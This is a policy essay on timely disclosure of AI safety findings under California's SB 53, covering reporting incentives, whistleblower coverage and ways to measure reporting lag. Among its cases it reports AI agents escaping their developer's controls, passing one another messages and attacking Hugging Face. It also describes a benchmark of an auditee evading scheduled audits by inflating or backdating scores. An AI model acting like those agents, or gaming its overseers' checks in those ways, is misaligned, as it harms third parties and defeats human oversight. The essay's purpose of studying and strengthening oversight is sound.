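The EPA presented the number of self-reported violations as a sign of success, but 511 of the 600 violations it highlighted in a 1998 newsletter came from GTE, a telephone company that had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. A missing report can still be serious if it concerns a dangerous chemical, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines the EPA proposed before any discount. The fines also suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious.

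The EPA's rules probably caused part of this imbalance, because companies got no penalty discount for disclosing the most harmful violations. An AI regulator that copied this exclusion would offer no discount for disclosing the findings it most needs.

Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, report more favourable results. Regulators inspected facilities less after they reported themselves, especially those with good records, and the facilities' compliance records later improved. Some of the improvement may not be real, since the paper also suggests that inspectors might treat such companies more leniently and cite them for fewer violations.

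Earlier studies reviewed by Toffel and Short found that companies are most likely to report themselves when they fear that regulators will catch them. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased self-reporting. It compared 551 companies that had reported their own violations with 551 whose violations had come to light in other ways. Regulators had probably been watching many companies in the second group closely, which would make an effect of inspections hard to detect. I therefore give more weight to the earlier studies, whose findings also fit the deterrence condition.

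An AI developer's penalty discount should depend on how serious the finding is, not on how many reports the developer files. Minor lapses could go into a quarterly list that earns no credit. Officials also shouldn't inspect a developer less because it reports often, or it could reduce scrutiny by repeatedly reporting minor lapses such as missing log entries.

### Confidential reports

Publicity from a report can also cost a developer money, for example by driving away customers or warning rivals. Suppose it would cost $100 million, which the developer could avoid by waiting ten days to report, until it had fixed the fault. The delay is then worth $150 million instead of $50 million. At a 10 percent detection rate, the fine needed to deter it rises from $500 million to $1.5 billion. If only officials see the report, the developer has no publicity cost to avoid, so a $500 million fine is enough.

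This is the best argument for California's decision to exempt incident reports from its public-records law. The legislature's stated reason was that the reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Brundage and colleagues agree that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential.

The public loses a good deal from this secrecy. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention customers or foreign governments. If an AI agent broke into another country's health portal, a prompt report to California might not reach that country. Outsiders also can't judge whether officials responded well, which matters because the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, according to LawAI.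 Secrecy also protects the developer's reputation, which removes a possible deterrent.

The anonymous yearly summary won't make up for much of this. With so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out most of the detail to keep readers from guessing which company is involved.

A time limit on secrecy would preserve most of the benefit. The regulator could immediately announce that it had received a report, with the dates of discovery and filing, and release the contents once the developer had fixed the fault or after 90 days. It would have to explain why it was keeping anything secret for longer. SB 53 already has a similar rule. A developer that redacts a safety document it publishes must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

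### Protecting employees who report

Employees often know about a finding long before a regulator could discover it, so protecting them from retaliation can raise the chance of detection. Suppose 20 people at a developer know that it is withholding a result. Each has a 1 percent chance of telling the authorities without legal protection and a 5 percent chance with it, and the regulator has no other way to find out.

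| People with protection | Chance that at least one reports | Fine needed to deter a ten-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | $275 million |
| 5 of 20 | 33% | $150 million |
| All 20 | 64% | $78 million |

The figures are invented and assume that people decide independently, though in practice each may wait for someone else to speak. They still illustrate why the number of people a law covers matters.

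SB 53 mainly protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law's transparency rules. The employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. If a covered employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

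Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations, including those of SB 53. They could therefore report their company for missing a deadline.

In the San Francisco Public Press investigation *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that lawmakers narrowed the bill's whistleblower protections between September 2 and 5, 2025. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and a panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, and LawAI notes that developers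 frequently use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group that had supported an early draft, said the final version covered only certain people and certain kinds of threats.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. Gandhi wanted to protect the public while taking seriously developers' concern for their trade secrets. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called it a bold step because it protects people who report dangerous practices that may not be illegal. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post employees' rights.

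The worry about trade secrets is reasonable but doesn't justify leaving out contractors. SB 53 protects reports to officials and superiors, not to the press, and it exempts covered employees' reports from the public-records law. Wiener is right that SB 53 goes further than California's general whistleblower law, but Winshell points out that laws for aviation, cars and railways already protected people, including contractors, who reported legal but unsafe practices.

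SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, contrary to a table in the investigation that lists the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. But the threshold is very high. LawAI observes that a danger of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. California's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, although an employee who sues can also win damages.

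In the invented case, the developer breaks no incident-reporting rule by keeping quiet about the failed test. SB 53 would protect a member of the safety team who reported the result, but only if they had reasonable cause to think the danger was catastrophic. An engineer outside the team who saw the same log would have no protection unless the developer had also broken a law, for example by misdescribing the result in public. A contractor or outside evaluator who ran the test would probably have none. If the law required developers to report such results, any employee could safely reveal that one had gone unreported. Lawmakers would still need to extend the same protection to contractors and evaluators.

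## Checking whether a rule brings evidence out on time

After a reporting rule takes effect, officials need to know whether evidence now reaches them sooner. They can't tell from the number of reports, which could rise because developers have become more open or because their models have become more dangerous. If a year passes without reports, nothing may have happened, or nobody may have complied.

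### What to measure

The most direct measure is the lag, the number of days between when a developer discovers a finding and when it reports it. Officials should look at the median lag, because one report that is a year late can distort the average. They should also look at how much time was left before the launch. In the invented case, staff had reason to believe the result on day 4 and officials needed it by day 13, so the longest acceptable lag was nine days.

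Reporting lags look shorter than they are if officials calculate them too early. Suppose a developer makes one finding a day for 30 days, and reports half of them after 5 days and half after 25. The true average lag is 15 days. But on day 30 the regulator has most of the quick reports and few of the slow ones, so the average lag among the reports it has is only about 8 days. Officials can avoid this by grouping findings by discovery date and waiting until the slow reports have had time to arrive.

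The lag also leaves out evidence that never arrives. To estimate how much goes unreported, officials need a source other than the developer's reports. An auditor could draw test logs at random, pick out the findings that the rule covers, and check which of them reached the regulator. If 6 of 20 findings never did, the best estimate of the unreported share is 30 percent, but with so small a sample the true share could easily be from 15 to 52 percent. The method misses any result that staff kept out of the logs.

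A good rule can lengthen the average lag between finding and report. Suppose developers make 40 findings a year and, before the rule, report 10 of them, each after 5 days. Under the rule, they report the same 10 after 5 days and another 20 after 14 days. The average lag rises from 5 days to 11, though officials receive three times as many findings. A better measure is the share of all findings that arrive within 15 days, which rises from 25 to 75 percent.

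Officials should also count how many published safety claims an outsider can check, since a developer can meet every deadline with statements that nobody can test.

### Forty reports under a 15-day limit

Suppose a regulator with a 15-day limit has received 40 reports, all on time, and 22 arrived on days 13 to 15. If each report were equally likely to arrive on any of the 15 days, the expected number in those three days would be 40 × 3/15 = 8, and 22 or more would arrive then about once in a million tries, so luck doesn't explain the cluster.

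That doesn't prove that developers were stalling, because honest reports needn't be evenly spread. Investigations might take about two weeks, a legal department might approve reports every other Friday, or staff might treat the deadline as the day the work is due.

The pattern could also come from false discovery dates, which would be worse than stalling. A developer that finishes its report 25 days after discovery can record a discovery date 12 days later than the real one, so the report appears to have arrived on day 13.

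Officials can distinguish these explanations if they can see the records behind the reports. If staff finished writing a report on day 5 and the company sent it on day 14, the company held it for nine days. If the most serious findings arrive last, the company's interests probably contribute to the delay, although serious findings may also take longer to check. A test log entry from before the reported discovery date would show that the date is false.

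From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and both define incidents almost exactly as California does. Officials will then also be able to compare when a developer reports the same incident to different states. If it reports to New York on day 3 and to California on day 14, it didn't need 14 days to write the report.

Few incidents may qualify, so it could take years to collect 40 reports. With only 10, an even spread would put an average of 2 in the last three days, and 5 or more would fall there by chance about 3 percent of the time. A regulator with so few reports would do better to read the file on each one than to rely on statistics.

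### Testing the disclosure-clock model

Buhai derives three predictions about timing from the model in which each party publicly sets how often it gets a chance to release evidence. Buhai suggests ways to test these predictions but doesn't test them.

One prediction is that when the true danger is more uncertain, parties stay silent for longer and then release several findings close together. A researcher could test this by comparing the months after a new generation of models appears, when outside estimates of the danger differ widely, with periods when they differ less. If disclosures come at random but at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the gaps between them is about equal to the average gap, so a larger standard deviation suggests bunching. For example, gaps of 1, 2, 1, 40, 2, 1, 1 and 40 days average 11 days, with a standard deviation of about 17.

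But developers also run many of their tests just before a launch, so their results would bunch even if they published each one immediately. The researcher should therefore check how old the results in each batch are. If results from March, May and July all come out on one day in August, the developer was holding some of them. That still wouldn't confirm Buhai's explanation, because Acharya and colleagues predict bunching after bad public news, and Kolb and Zhou predict it when evidence carries no date.

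Buhai also predicts that parties with a larger reputational stake report sooner. Comparing companies is a poor test of this, because the best-known ones also have larger safety teams and more lawyers. A better test would follow one party whose stake changes, such as an evaluator that starts to depend on grants awarded for openness. The prediction concerns a reputation for being accurate and open. Companies also want a reputation for safe products, which gives them a reason to delay bad news, so the most prominent developers could be the slowest to report.

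The last prediction is that parties who favour deployment report good news faster than bad news. Bad news may take everyone longer to check, so the test needs a neutral party for comparison.

| | Reassuring results | Alarming results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 6 days | 16 days | 10 days |
| Independent evaluator | 8 days | 12 days | 4 days |

In this invented example, checking accounts for about four days of the developer's extra delay, and the developer's interest in deployment may account for the other six. An auditor who favours caution should show the opposite pattern. Officials can't run this test on incident reports alone, because those contain only bad news. They would also need dates for reassuring results, which a register of tests could supply. For all three tests, researchers should leave out announced pauses, when silence carries no information.

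### Who knew what in the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much a measured lag depends on the date of discovery. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles the main dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in OpenAI's research environment start leaving one another messages in an internal software store |
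| July 4 | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI revokes the compromised credentials, deletes the messages and reports the flaw they used to the software's vendor |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that autonomous AI agents have attacked it; OpenAI asks whether the attack has affected OpenAI |
| July 19 | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own systems and investigates |
| July 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learns that it already has because the attackers used them, and realises that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents |

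OpenAI had publicly admitted responsibility by July 22, the date of a news item linked in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). The next table shows the time from each possible discovery date to that admission, and when a report would have been due if the state deadlines had applied.

| What counts as discovery | Days until the public admission | Due under a 72-hour limit | Due under a 15-day limit |
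|---|---|---|---|
| The outage on July 4 | 18 | July 7 | July 19 |
| The attack on OpenAI's systems, July 19 | 3 | July 22 | August 3 |
| The link to Hugging Face, July 20 | 2 | July 23 | August 4 |

Once OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked another company, it said so within two days, which is fast by the standards of these laws. But if the outage counts as discovery, OpenAI would have missed both deadlines. A report on July 7 would have reached officials nine days before Hugging Face's announcement, and perhaps before the attack.

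Most of the delay before July 19 seems to have occurred because nobody connected the facts. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it, and OpenAI hadn't linked its agents' records to the attack. OpenAI's technical report lists the activity in May and early July as relevant events before the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. A duty to log every alarming result might have helped someone connect these signs. Another reason to require such a log is that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages on July 4, which destroyed evidence unless the company kept copies.

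The attack was one of many incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says it subpoenaed details and received mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reported the accusation that OpenAI had withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". These are one side's allegations in a new lawsuit. If they are accurate, OpenAI disclosed its most famous incident within days while officials still lacked the details of dozens of others in November, so the Hugging Face case alone makes the company look more open than it was.

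Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did. This fits the prediction that bad public news triggers more disclosures. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that the news prompted both companies to search their logs and report what they found. The dates when the companies discovered the breakouts would settle which explanation is right.

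### What OpenAI asked California to change

According to Constantin, none of this triggered SB 53, and Pho reported that the state considers the attack to fall below the law's reporting threshold. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in doesn't seem to have caused any of these. The state's lawsuit instead relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

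On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

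The proposed definition would fix an important gap by covering conduct that *could* compromise information, even if nobody has died. It would clearly include the attack on Hugging Face. But it probably wouldn't include the outage on July 4, when the agents had broken into OpenAI's own software rather than a third party's. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal might not qualify either, since the agent reportedly reached no personal information. A definition that included escapes from a developer's own controls would start the deadline earlier. Developers would also need a deadline for reporting what their monitoring finds.

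### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September 2026 complaint concerns disclosures that outsiders expected but did not get. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. Forlini reports that the promised risk tiers, for dangers such as cyber offence and loss of control, were missing from the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, argued that the law lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules.

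OpenAI replied that it still bases its management of serious risks on an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. This reply is somewhat convincing for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had disclosed the risk by publishing an assessment that gave Astra its highest rating, "critical". It is much less convincing for loss of control, which the watchdog says the older framework doesn't assess at all.

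A small nonprofit could spot this gap because it knew which documents should exist and when they were due. By September 14, the GPT-5.6 preview had been out for at least 76 days without its tiers. No outsider could work out how late an incident report is, because only the developer knows that an incident has happened. A rule is therefore easier to check if it requires developers to publish an entry for every model, even if the entry is only "no finding".

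### Commitments that change without notice

Measuring lateness against a company's promises works only if the promises don't change. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks that could still be found, and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. A change counted as material if it altered who must act, how strong the duty was, what it covered, what triggered it, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether a reader would learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision.

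Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The account didn't mention 118 of them at all. For another 134, it named the general kind of commitment but not what had changed. The strict measure of silence counts both groups:

$$\frac{118+134}{392} = 64\%.$$

Counting only the changes that went entirely unmentioned gives 30 percent. The other four revisions were xAI's, which published no account of them.

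Across all 12 revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the strict measure, companies did not mention 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. It later dropped the doubling and the dates but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

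Longer explanations didn't clearly help. Companies that listed more individual changes tended to leave fewer out, but Zhu found that only a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, identified every change. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change within 30 days, but the company can do so without listing what changed. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction.

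The exact percentages depend on judgement. AI models did much of the coding, Zhu settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the changes independently. When other AI models recoded a sample, they often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, though the main patterns remained. Grouping changes by section of the document instead of by commitment lowers the strict figure to 49 percent. Zhu also warns against reading silence as intent to conceal.

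Although the study doesn't measure delays, it matters for timing because a company could replace a promise to test every three months with a promise to test "regularly", and a late test would no longer count as late. Officials should keep a dated copy of each version of the promise and judge each test by the version in force when the test was due.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, checked whether readers could verify AI companies' claims about their models' performance, safety and reliability using the information released with those claims. The audit scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 companies on six criteria. Only 21 percent, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the companies ran their tests, and a lack of access to what a reader would need to repeat those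 tests.

The other claims aren't necessarily false. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few to rank companies or show a trend. Still, the result suggests that much of what developers publish isn't hard evidence, so publishing it sooner would achieve less than the economic models imply.

A regulator can demand the missing details but may not be able to check them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which concerns disclosures about training data, treats checking disclosures as a separate task from obtaining them. It argues that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies, which lack expertise in AI, probably can't investigate misleading disclosures.

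### Inspections that a company can see coming

Even a regulator with the right expertise can miss misreporting if the company knows when the regulator will check. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a score between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds and an auditor that compares some of those scores with the true values. The company can inflate its score by 0.05 or mislead the auditor in other ways.

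| What the company does | When the auditor checks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inflates every report | Every third round | Auditor catches it at the first check |
| Inflates reports only between checks | Any schedule the company can see | Auditor never catches it |
| Inflates every report | Four random rounds, kept secret | Auditor catches it in all 30 runs |
| Guesses the secret rounds and reports honestly in those | Four random rounds, kept secret | Auditor catches it in all 30 runs |
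| Reports the true score from two rounds earlier | Every third round | Auditor takes about three times as long to catch it as an inflated score |

Choosing the rounds at random makes no difference if the company can see the schedule. Keeping the schedule secret makes cheating very risky, since the company has to guess all four rounds out of 12, and there are 495 possible combinations. But secrecy alone doesn't stop the misreporting, because the company in the simulation keeps misreporting after the auditor catches it. An actual regulator would also need a penalty.

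The bottom row is the most relevant to timing. An old score can be close to the current one, so it looks less suspicious than an invented one. An auditor who checks only whether a score is plausible may not notice that it is out of date, so auditors should also check when the test was run.

A company can also escape by reporting on fewer cases. The auditor allows for random error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

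where $p$ is the reported score and $n$ the number of cases. For a score of 0.5, this margin is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. An inflation of 0.05 therefore stands out in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. Requiring at least 500 cases solves this, though the auditor will then also flag honest companies that have little data.

The benchmark shows that a regulator can publish the dates on which reports are due, which makes silence easier to interpret, and still keep secret which logs it will compare with those reports. It isn't evidence about how real companies behave, because Burnat and Davidson invented its numbers and don't model what a company gains by cheating.

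### The data regulators don't yet publish

The Hugging Face timeline is the only real-world evidence in this section that measures a delay between discovery and disclosure, and it covers one incident. The 80 other incidents could show much more, but without their dates they are evidence only about completeness. The Midas Project's complaint is also mainly about completeness, although the release dates show how long the tiers have been missing. Zhu's study measures only whether companies give a full account of their changes, and Chaudhury's measures only whether outsiders can check a claim. None of this evidence can show whether SB 53 has made developers report sooner.

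The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, so it would be odd if the state couldn't say how promptly that evidence arrives. The first of the states' anonymous yearly summaries isn't due until 2027. To make the summaries useful for judging timeliness, regulators would need to publish:

- the number of reports received, with the median lag and the share that arrived late or in the last few days;
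- the same figures for the most serious incidents;
- the number of reportable findings that auditors or investigators discovered and developers hadn't reported;
- how long officials took to respond.

The states' reporting forms don't have to include the date of discovery, so even officials can't calculate the lag unless they ask for more than the law requires. They also have no reliable record of how long developers took to disclose incidents before the laws existed, so they can't make a simple before-and-after comparison. They could ask each developer for the discovery and disclosure dates of its 2025 incidents, but developers would be relying on old records and would have an interest in the answer.

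The three states could publish combined figures to make it harder to guess which company was late, provided they count only once any incident reported to all three.
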